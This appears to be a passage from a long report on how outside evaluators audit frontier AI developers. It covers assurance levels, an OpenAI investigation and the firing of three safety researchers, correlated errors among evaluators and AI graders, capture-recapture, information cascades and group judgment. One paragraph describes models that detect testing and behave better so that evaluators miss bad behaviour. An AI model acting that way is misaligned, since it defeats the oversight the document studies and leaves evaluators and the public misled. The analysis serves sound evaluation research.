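The critics were right about the scope, because good answers to seven questions could not reveal problems those questions didn't cover. It is harder to argue that OpenAI controlled the findings. On 3 August the researchers asked for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the limitations clearly. OpenAI accepted the offer. When the researchers warned in the next draft that important events might be missing, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited them back. This is roughly what Milgrom and Roberts would predict when an evaluator can identify a gap and is free to tell the public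 about it.

### How much does an audit take on trust?

A reader of an evaluation needs to know how much of it rests on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels partly to answer this. At each higher level, auditors see more for themselves and assume less:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them |
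| 2 (moderate) | Months | That the samples they check are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3 (high) | Several years | That monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Very little, mainly that nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

At level 1, auditors test the model and read a limited amount of internal material. They can find obvious dangers and glaring contradictions in the documents, but they cannot detect concealment. At level 2, they also repeat some of the company's tests, examine records of decisions and interview staff from several departments, so they can catch a company that reports only its favourable results. At level 3, they have authority to examine any system, process or decision. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, and requires several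 teams "with no shared dependencies" to check the company separately.

Moving up a level mainly lowers c, the chance that a fact never reaches any auditor, whereas adding auditors at the same level does not lower it. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Five level 1 audits would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and all five teams might still believe the same false statement. For a risk that the company has reason to hide, one deeper audit may well be the better purchase.

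Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The Hugging Face investigation does not match any single level. It lasted six days, which is short even for level 1, but the researchers interviewed staff and tested whether the company's records were complete, which is closer to level 2.

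### Employees as a second source

Employees can tell evaluators what the official material leaves out. They may know that a test failed before it passed, or that a documented safeguard does not work in practice. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled its datasets. In the formula, c falls by half if employees would reveal half of the facts that the documents omit.

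This source works only if employees feel safe using it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation.

The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September a news site, The Information, had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and asked to see the three researchers' messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal.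 Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's research leaders said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they also said that the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

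The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve that ability. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

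Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the actual problem unclear.

OpenAI has not published details of the violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can do useful work with an evaluator and still break a rule about how to do it, especially a vague one. Korbak called using disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they are a problem for the evaluator too, because a finding is hard to defend when no record of its source remains.

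Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. Korbak reported hearing from colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties, according to Hindustan Times. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured the effect. But an evaluator would have difficulty noticing it, since a frightened employee may give the same answers as one with nothing to report.

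In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside evaluators and to keep its promise to embed them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that OpenAI would have said so in any case, and that employees would need more convincing evidence that speaking up was safe. Mowshowitz later judged that the terms OpenAI gave its embedded assessors in November fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

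### Should evaluators keep to official material?

A developer has reasons, most obviously security, to limit evaluators to documents it has approved and employees it has chosen. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders on the Hugging Face investigation could not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with deep access could learn how to get past a model's safeguards, or could unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. A company also loses track of who knows what if every employee may decide what to share.

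These dangers justify controls on how evaluators obtain information, but the developer does not need to choose all the evidence. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list protections that other industries use, including on-site reading rooms, escorts, accounts that expire and logs of who opened which file. An evaluator can work under all of these protections and still ask for a document the developer did not offer.

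Even then, some secrets may be too valuable to share. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, one of which is model architecture, the internal design of its models. The rule is clear and protects employees who follow it. But the researchers dismissed by OpenAI had warned that new architectures could make models harder to monitor, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to ask about architecture will find that risk difficult to assess. The exclusion is at least public, so readers know where to be sceptical.

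Another reason to prefer official material is that several people have usually checked it for accuracy, whereas an employee may know only part of a project, repeat a rumour or hold a grudge. OpenAI's feedback improved the Hugging Face investigation, for example when the company's more thorough search found transcripts that the researchers had missed. Yet the first official selection of transcripts was badly incomplete, and for a week OpenAI's official view of its own agents was wrong. An evaluator does better to treat an employee's remark as a reason to look for records than to ignore it or publish it unchecked.

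Developers can also argue that it is unfair to criticise them based on remarks they have never heard and cannot answer. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, provided this does not give them undue influence over the conclusions. An evaluator can offer that opportunity by telling the company what is alleged, without naming the employee who spoke, and considering its reply before publication. In a small team, however, the details alone may identify the employee. The evaluator may then need to find the same fact in the company's records before raising it, which it can do only if it has the right to request them.

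## How much does a second independent evaluator add?

Two evaluators can overlook the same problem even when the developer has given them everything they need. The calculation in the previous section overstates how useful extra evaluators usually are, because it assumes that evaluators overlook facts independently.

Suppose each of two evaluators misses a problem with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (the Greek letter rho). If ρ is 0, knowing that one evaluator missed the problem does not help to predict whether the other did. If ρ is 1, they always miss the same problems. The probability that both miss it is:

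p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the risk that independent evaluators would leave. The second is the extra risk from correlated error. With p = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss the problem | Chance that B misses a problem that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 100% |

Out of 100 problems, one evaluator alone would miss 20. A second, equally able evaluator would catch 16 of those if its misses were independent of the first's, but only 8 if the two evaluators' misses had a correlation of 0.5. A less able evaluator can be the better addition, because one that missed half of all problems, independently of the first, would catch 10 of the 20.

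Evaluators' errors will be correlated if some problems are harder to find than others, even if the evaluators never talk to each other. Suppose each evaluator finds every problem in the easy half and misses 40% of the hard half, or 20% of all problems. Two evaluators working separately will both miss the same 16% of the hard problems, or 8% of all problems, which is a correlation of 0.25.

### Averages and votes

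Some findings are measurements, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can complete, and several evaluators' measurements can be averaged. If n measurements are equally precise and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent measurements:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent evaluators. Ten count as about 1.8, and adding more can never bring the total above 2, because the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, five would count as about 3.6. Making a few evaluators less alike can therefore help more than hiring many more.

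Other findings are yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a developer's safety argument is convincing. The classic result about these is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If voters judge independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above 50%, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time in a group of three and 94% in a group of five.

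The jury theorem's weak point is its assumption that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still cast correlated votes, because they share evidence, concepts or methods. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when jurors share the same evidence, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. Similarly, a developer's omissions limit what any number of evaluators can find.

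Majority voting is also the wrong way to combine some findings. If four evaluators fail to get past a model's safeguards and one succeeds, the safeguards can be bypassed.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence directly in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

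In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Nine versions came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million.

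Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126 tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes without any contact, even across the two universities. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these errors. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version with several of the common faults.

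The experiment used one small program, written by students, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had involved in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote that separate versions do make a system more reliable, but that experts disagree about how much and the dependence between versions is hard to measure.

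It may be impossible to measure how much a second evaluator adds when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that when software must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions of it fail independently. Evaluators looking for a catastrophic behaviour that appears once in many millions of uses face the same difficulty. They can estimate how often they both miss common problems, but they may not learn much from this about how often they both miss rare ones.

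### Estimating what nobody has found

If two evaluators search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings shows roughly how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a new catch are marked. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs.

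Suppose evaluator A finds 20 flaws, evaluator B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. B found half of A's flaws, so B's search seems to catch about half of all flaws. Since B found 15, the total is probably about 30. Together, A and B found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 unseen. In general, the estimated total is A's count multiplied by B's count, divided by the number of flaws they share.

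The result depends heavily on how they worked:

| How A and B worked | A's flaws | B's flaws | Shared | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, over the same ground | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| B read A's list first and confirmed 15 items | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Each searched a different half | 20 | 15 | 0 | 35 | None | Unknown |

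When B only confirms items from A's list, the search looks complete, although the system is the same as before and the evaluators have found five fewer flaws. When they divide the work, they find more flaws, but none appears in both halves, so the formula would divide by zero. If a single flaw did appear in both, the estimate would be 300, which would be just as uninformative.

Even when the evaluators search separately, the system must stay the same throughout, so the comparison is invalid if the developer updates the model between the two tests. The evaluators must also recognise when they have found the same flaw. If A and B describe one jailbreak in different words and count it as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. False alarms can also raise the estimate.

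The hardest condition to meet is that every flaw is equally easy to find. Imagine 40 flaws, half of which each evaluator finds 90% of the time and half only 10% of the time. On average, each evaluator finds 20 flaws, and about 16 of those are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 24 flaws, barely more than the two have already found between them, but they have missed about 16.

Researchers have tested the method on software inspections, in which several people separately read a document or program and list its defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that software does not fully meet the method's conditions and that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. They got better results with a correction based on past experience. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture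 Models* reports that the estimates are also sometimes extremely high or low.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared several versions of the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They recommend one that allows some flaws to be harder to find than others, together with a formula called the jackknife. For two inspectors, the simplest jackknife takes the number of different flaws found and adds half the number that only one of them found. In the example of the 40 flaws, it gives about 27, which is better than 24 but still far too low, because two lists contain very little information about flaws that hardly anyone can find.

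The same caution appears in recent work on AI. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses capture–recapture to estimate how many useful changes to a model's prompt remain undiscovered. It treats the estimate as a minimum that covers only changes its search method could have found. An evaluator could reasonably read a capture–recapture estimate of unseen flaws the same way, as a good reason to keep looking if it is high but only weak evidence that the search is finished if it is low.

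According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the calculation requires only the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found. Evaluators could publish those three numbers without describing any vulnerabilities. The published accounts of the 2025 tests of Anthropic's safeguards and of METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI do not include these counts.

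### Why AI evaluators may err together

Evaluators of AI systems can make the same mistakes for several reasons. One is that they use the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These can contain faults, like the misnamed file in the international network's cybersecurity exercise. Repeating a faulty benchmark reduces random error in the results but doesn't remove the error caused by the fault.

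Evaluators' staff may also think alike. People who studied the same subjects, worked at the same few companies and read the same papers will probably look for similar dangers. The effect is hard to measure because evaluators rarely publish separate lists of problems to compare. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that recruiting from different institutions is not enough to remove it.

The best measurements are of the AI models that many evaluators use as graders. Two evaluators might use graders from different companies and assume the graders' mistakes are unrelated.

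In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

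A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Two studies from 2026 applied the effective-number formula to panels of AI graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The right answer was the one most of 100 people chose. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. A majority of the nine was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model did as well as the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the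 time.

People disagreed on some of the questions, so part of this "error" may be a defensible reading that the models share. But Kohli got a similar effective number, 2.0, on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. For human annotators on the sentence questions, the figure was between 4.0 and 5.8. People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less than the models' errors.

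Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten graders built from five small open models counted as only 3.5 independent ones. They then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent graders.

These results don't justify preferring the weaker graders, because two of them are more likely to both be wrong. When asked to compare two responses directly, the small models were wrong about 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. The formula for two evaluators then gives a 16% chance that both are wrong, compared with about 5% for two of the stronger models. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

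Pairing a strong model with a small one does slightly better still. Errors by the two kinds of model had a correlation of only 0.07, so both models in the pair would be wrong about 4% of the time. But they would disagree on roughly a third of the items, compared with 6% or 7% for two strong models, and a person would have to settle those cases. That might be workable for an evaluator with plenty of expert time, but probably not for one with four days to test a model.

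Changing the prompt, by contrast, may do little to reduce shared errors. In their main test, Hossain and colleagues found that graders using the same style of prompt shared no more errors than graders using different styles. They recommend checking the graders against a small set of answers that people have marked carefully, which can reveal mistakes that every grader makes. Two evaluators could each have a different group of people mark such a set, since any error in shared marks would affect both.

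The system being tested can itself cause correlated errors. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, every evaluator whose tests look artificial will miss the same bad behaviour. Adding evaluators of the same kind cannot reduce this risk, just as it cannot reduce the risk that a developer omits a fact from everyone's documents. An evaluator who studies records of real use, or the model's internal workings, might reduce it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes a related danger, that developers will fit their systems too closely to the audits they expect. This is easier if all evaluators use the same well-known test, because a developer then has only one test to prepare for.

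### Repeating a test or splitting the ground

Two evaluators with limited time must decide whether to examine the same risks or different ones. A simple calculation favours splitting. An evaluator who is the first to search an area finds a share 1 − p of its problems. A colleague who searches it again adds only p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other shows how much more important the searched area must be than an unsearched one before it is worth searching again:

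1 / (p(1 − ρ))

| Share of problems each evaluator misses | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |

"Important" here means the number of problems an area probably contains, weighted by the harm they could do. If evaluators are good at finding problems, a second search of the same area is worthwhile only when that area is far more important than the neglected ones, as help with a biological weapon is compared with minor rudeness from a chatbot. If they miss most problems, as they may with a new kind of risk, a second search is nearly as useful as searching a neglected area.

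The calculation counts only missed problems, but a repeat can also correct a false result, as it did with Singapore's mathematics score. Repeating a test therefore makes most sense when a single number will decide something, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The repeat should use newly written code and prompts. Rerunning the original code would show how much the score varies by chance, but it would also reproduce any errors.

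A reported problem is also easier to check than a report that none was found. A developer can test a reported jailbreak directly, but the only way to check a report that no jailbreak was found is to search again. Evaluators with time to repeat only a few tests would do well to choose ones that gave reassuring results about the gravest risks.

Two evaluators can also examine the same risk with different methods, and there is good evidence that this helps. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that using one method twice is never more effective than it would be if the two attempts missed faults independently, and is less effective whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different methods can be more effective than independence would predict if each is good at finding what the other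 misses.

They illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling programs. Psychologists had planted 16 faults in two programs, then asked 27 students to look for them by reading the code and 36 others by running tests. The two groups had trouble with different faults. The testers missed one fault 94% of the time that the readers missed only 15% of the time, while the readers missed another 81% of the time that the testers missed 28% of the time. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults various pairs would leave:

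| Who looks for faults | Faults left |
|---|---|
| One reader | 42.6% |
| Two readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% |

If the two members' results were independent, the expected figure for the mixed pair would be 20.6%, and the actual pair did slightly better than that. It also did better than two readers, even though readers did better than testers on average. The participants were students looking for planted faults, and the advantage was clearer in one program than in the other. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator who attacks a model's safeguards and one who reads the developer's monitoring records may find more together than two who attack the safeguards.

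Apollo Research argues that auditing organisations should specialise, but that several should also work on the same tasks at once, because multiple audits reduce the chance of failure most when their methods are uncorrelated. The four assessors in OpenAI's embedded assessments tend to specialise, so their work overlaps little, which makes it hard to estimate what they have missed.

A compromise is to divide most of the system between the evaluators and have both search a small part of it separately. Suppose that in the shared part A finds 8 flaws, B finds 6, and 4 are the same. A found two-thirds of B's flaws and B found half of A's, so those are their rough success rates, and the estimated total for the shared part is 12. If A then finds 12 flaws in its own part and B finds 9 in its own, each of those parts probably contains about 18. Together they have found 31 of an estimated 48 flaws,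 so they know that many remain, which they could not have learned from a complete split. The estimate assumes that the shared part is typical of the rest, so choosing it at random is safer than letting the evaluators or the developer pick it.

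## When does seeing another evaluator's findings help or harm judgment?

Evaluators who search separately can estimate how much they have both missed, and seeing each other's lists too early would spoil that estimate. But while they search separately, neither can use what the other has learned. For decades, economists and psychologists have studied the benefits and dangers of seeing other people's judgments, mostly in experiments with students.

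### How agreement can spread without evidence

An evaluator that hears two others have called a model safe has good reason to think it is safe. If that reason outweighs the evaluator's own test results, its verdict will only repeat theirs. Economists call it an information cascade when each person reasonably follows earlier verdicts and ignores their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper.

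To apply their basic model to evaluators, suppose an AI system is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. Each evaluator runs one test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, and reports whichever verdict seems more likely. The evaluators report in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

1. Evaluator A's test is reassuring. A puts the chance that the system is harmless at 80% and reports "safe".
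2. Evaluator B can infer A's test result from A's verdict. If B's test is also reassuring, B reports "safe". If it is alarming, the two tests cancel out and B tosses a coin.
3. Evaluator C sees two "safe" verdicts, but C's own test is alarming. It cancels A's test, so the answer depends on B's verdict. After A's report, B would say "safe" 90% of the time if the system were harmless and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. The chance that it is harmless is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and C reports "safe".
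4. Evaluator D knows that C would have reported "safe" whatever its test showed, so D learns nothing from C. D is in the position C was in and also reports "safe", as does everyone after D.

Ten evaluators might then agree based on one test and a coin toss. The formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive gives a long queue a 14% chance of settling on the wrong verdict. A single evaluator would be wrong 20% of the time, and a majority of five who reported separately about 6% of the time. Adding evaluators would make the majority of separate reports more accurate but would hardly help the queue, because 84% of queues have already settled after two reports.

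*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached a similar result. In its example, 100 people choose between restaurants A and B, and A has a slightly better reputation. Ninety-nine people have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person goes by reputation and chooses A, and all 100 end up in the worse restaurant. If the second person had ignored the first person's choice, the third would have learned that the second person's information favoured B, and the rest would have chosen B.

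Copying therefore harms whoever comes later. Banerjee concludes that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. This is the theoretical case for staged sharing. Banerjee also notes that the loss disappears in this model when there are only two people, since nobody comes after the second. But when two evaluators report on an AI system, a regulator or customer who reads both reports comes after them, and will learn less from a copied verdict than from a separate one.

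The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested whether people behave this way in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly picked one of two urns, one with mostly "a" balls and the other with mostly "b" balls. Students took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. In the main version of the experiment, the early announcements made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them.

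Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and added a version in which people had an incentive to match what others reported. They again saw substantial cascades. An evaluator may have a similar incentive, because if it is the only one to report a problem and turns out to be wrong, it could lose credibility and perhaps access to the next model.

Cascades can form only when people see earlier verdicts without the evidence behind them. If C had published its estimate of 60% instead of the word "safe", D could have worked out that C's test was alarming, since a reassuring test would have led C to an estimate of 96%. Readers would also have learned that C saw a 40% chance of danger. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone sees the earlier evidence. In that version, even a person who goes along with the others adds to the evidence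 everyone can see, and enough contrary evidence will eventually change the group's mind.

### Facts that only one evaluator holds

Seeing other people's evidence can also reveal an answer that nobody could have reached alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Each person therefore sees two facts against the suspect and one in favour, and would vote "guilty". If they shared what they knew, they would see three facts in the suspect's favour and two against.

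Psychologists call this a hidden profile, where each person's share of the facts points to the wrong answer and only the combined facts point to the right one. Working independently doesn't prevent the error, because the three people could each reason perfectly from their own facts and still all reach the wrong answer.

Discussion often fails to bring out information that only some members of a group have, as Stasser and Titus (1985) found in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictitious candidates for student president. One candidate had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while the others had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about all four of the best candidate's weaknesses but only two of the strengths, a different two for each person. Together,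 the members of each group still had all the information, and they knew that others might have facts they lacked.

| What members read | Members preferring the best candidate before discussion | After discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial facts favouring one rival | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial facts, with members split between two rivals | 21% | 17% | 12% |

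Discussion slightly reduced support for the best candidate in the groups that most needed to discover that candidate's strengths. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to make groups share more, but groups whose members disagreed did no better. Only seven of the 38 groups whose members had only some of the facts chose the best candidate, and in all seven at least two members had preferred that candidate from the start.

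Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to mention facts that support the view they already hold, and groups are more likely to discuss a fact that everyone knows, simply because more people can bring it up. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group has a 76% chance of hearing a fact they all know, but only a 30% chance of hearing a fact that just one of them knows.

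*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend a greater proportion of the discussion on facts everyone already knew, so inviting more evaluators to a meeting may not bring out more of what each one knows.

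Better incentives may not solve the problem either. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes rated every characteristic of the candidates, so that participants could not disagree about what counted as a strength, and paid them for choosing the best candidate. Groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Even when someone mentions the missing facts, the group may not decide well. Rothmund (2011) explains that groups may give little weight to what they discuss and instead negotiate between their initial preferences. People also tend to discount a new fact if it counts against their own view. Discussing such facts can still help. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed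 affected the quality of their decisions.

For evaluators, the shared facts would be things like the developer's system card, its briefings and the scores on well-known benchmarks. Evaluators could easily spend an hour discussing these in a meeting and never reach an odd result that only one of them saw, on its last day of testing. It would be safer for each evaluator to start by writing a list of what it thinks only it has seen.

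### Do estimates improve when people see one another's?

Many findings are numbers, and two well-known experiments seem to reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether people estimate numbers better after seeing other people's estimates.

When error is measured as squared distance from the truth, the error of a group's average equals the average error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a model can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and two evaluators estimate 40% and 64%. Their average, 52%, is only 2 points off because their errors mostly cancel out. If they compare figures and both settle on 52%, each becomes much more accurate, but the average doesn't change. A reader who sees only the revised figures won't know that the evaluators originally differed by 24 points.

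*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result from an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in groups of 12 and estimated facts such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Depending on the question, they saw none of the others' estimates, the group's average after each round, or everyone's estimates.

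When the students saw the others' answers, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range, which made the range a worse guide to the truth. The students nevertheless became more confident. This is dangerous for someone who relies on several evaluators, because they can easily mistake close agreement and high confidence for strong evidence.

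Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence can make groups more accurate. They asked people to estimate quantities, such as the number of calories in a meal, and to revise their answers after learning about other people's. The group's estimate improved in decentralised networks, where everyone was equally well connected, but tended to get worse in centralised networks, where one person influenced everyone else.

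The proposed explanation is that people with more accurate first estimates tend to change them less. If everyone has equal influence, the others gradually move toward these people's estimates, and the group's average becomes more accurate. In a centralised network, the group moves toward the central person's estimate, whether or not it is accurate.

Several differences help to reconcile the results, though centralisation is not one of them, because nobody had a central position in the Zurich groups either:

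- Lorenz and colleagues did see the group's error fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. The two experiments therefore disagree about the size and reliability of an improvement more than about its direction.
- The improvement in Zurich may have been partly accidental. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average far too high. For the population density of Switzerland, the true figure was 184 people per square kilometre and the average first guess was 2,644. Seeing such an average pulled low guesses upward, toward the truth.
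- The starting estimates matter as well as the network. Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four sets of data covering 4,002 people. The effect of influence depended on how the shape of the network combined with the distribution of people's first estimates.
- The experiments also emphasised different outcomes. Becker and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the group's estimate became more accurate, while much of the Zurich paper concerns lost diversity and unearned confidence. A group can gain accuracy and lose diversity at the same time.

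In both experiments, people wrote down their own estimate before seeing anyone else's. Both therefore tested a form of staged sharing, and neither showed what happens when people see another estimate first. Even the discouraging result from Zurich is only a weak argument against sharing if evaluators keep their first estimates. They can publish both their first and revised estimates, so readers can see how far they disagreed initially and how they responded to the disagreement.

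The result about centralised networks suggests that the developer's own figures could distort evaluators' judgment. If a developer tells every evaluator that its model scored 30% on a dangerous task, that figure has the most central position possible. An evaluator that gets 55% may assume its set-up is faulty and look for the fault, whereas one that gets 31% may not check at all. Evaluators could avoid this by recording their own score before asking for the developer's.

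### Separate judgment first, then exchange

In the experiments, a group can outperform its members in two ways, which Hastie (2016) contrasts. Averaging cancels out unrelated errors, while discussion lets members combine the different facts they know. Evaluators who never talk can't combine what they know, but they may lose the benefit of averaging if they talk too early.

The best-known attempt to get the benefits of both independence and sharing is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer questions privately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons for the most unusual ones. The experts can revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much. The facilitator usually takes the median of the last round as the group's answer. Anonymity makes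 it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate and easier for others to change their minds.

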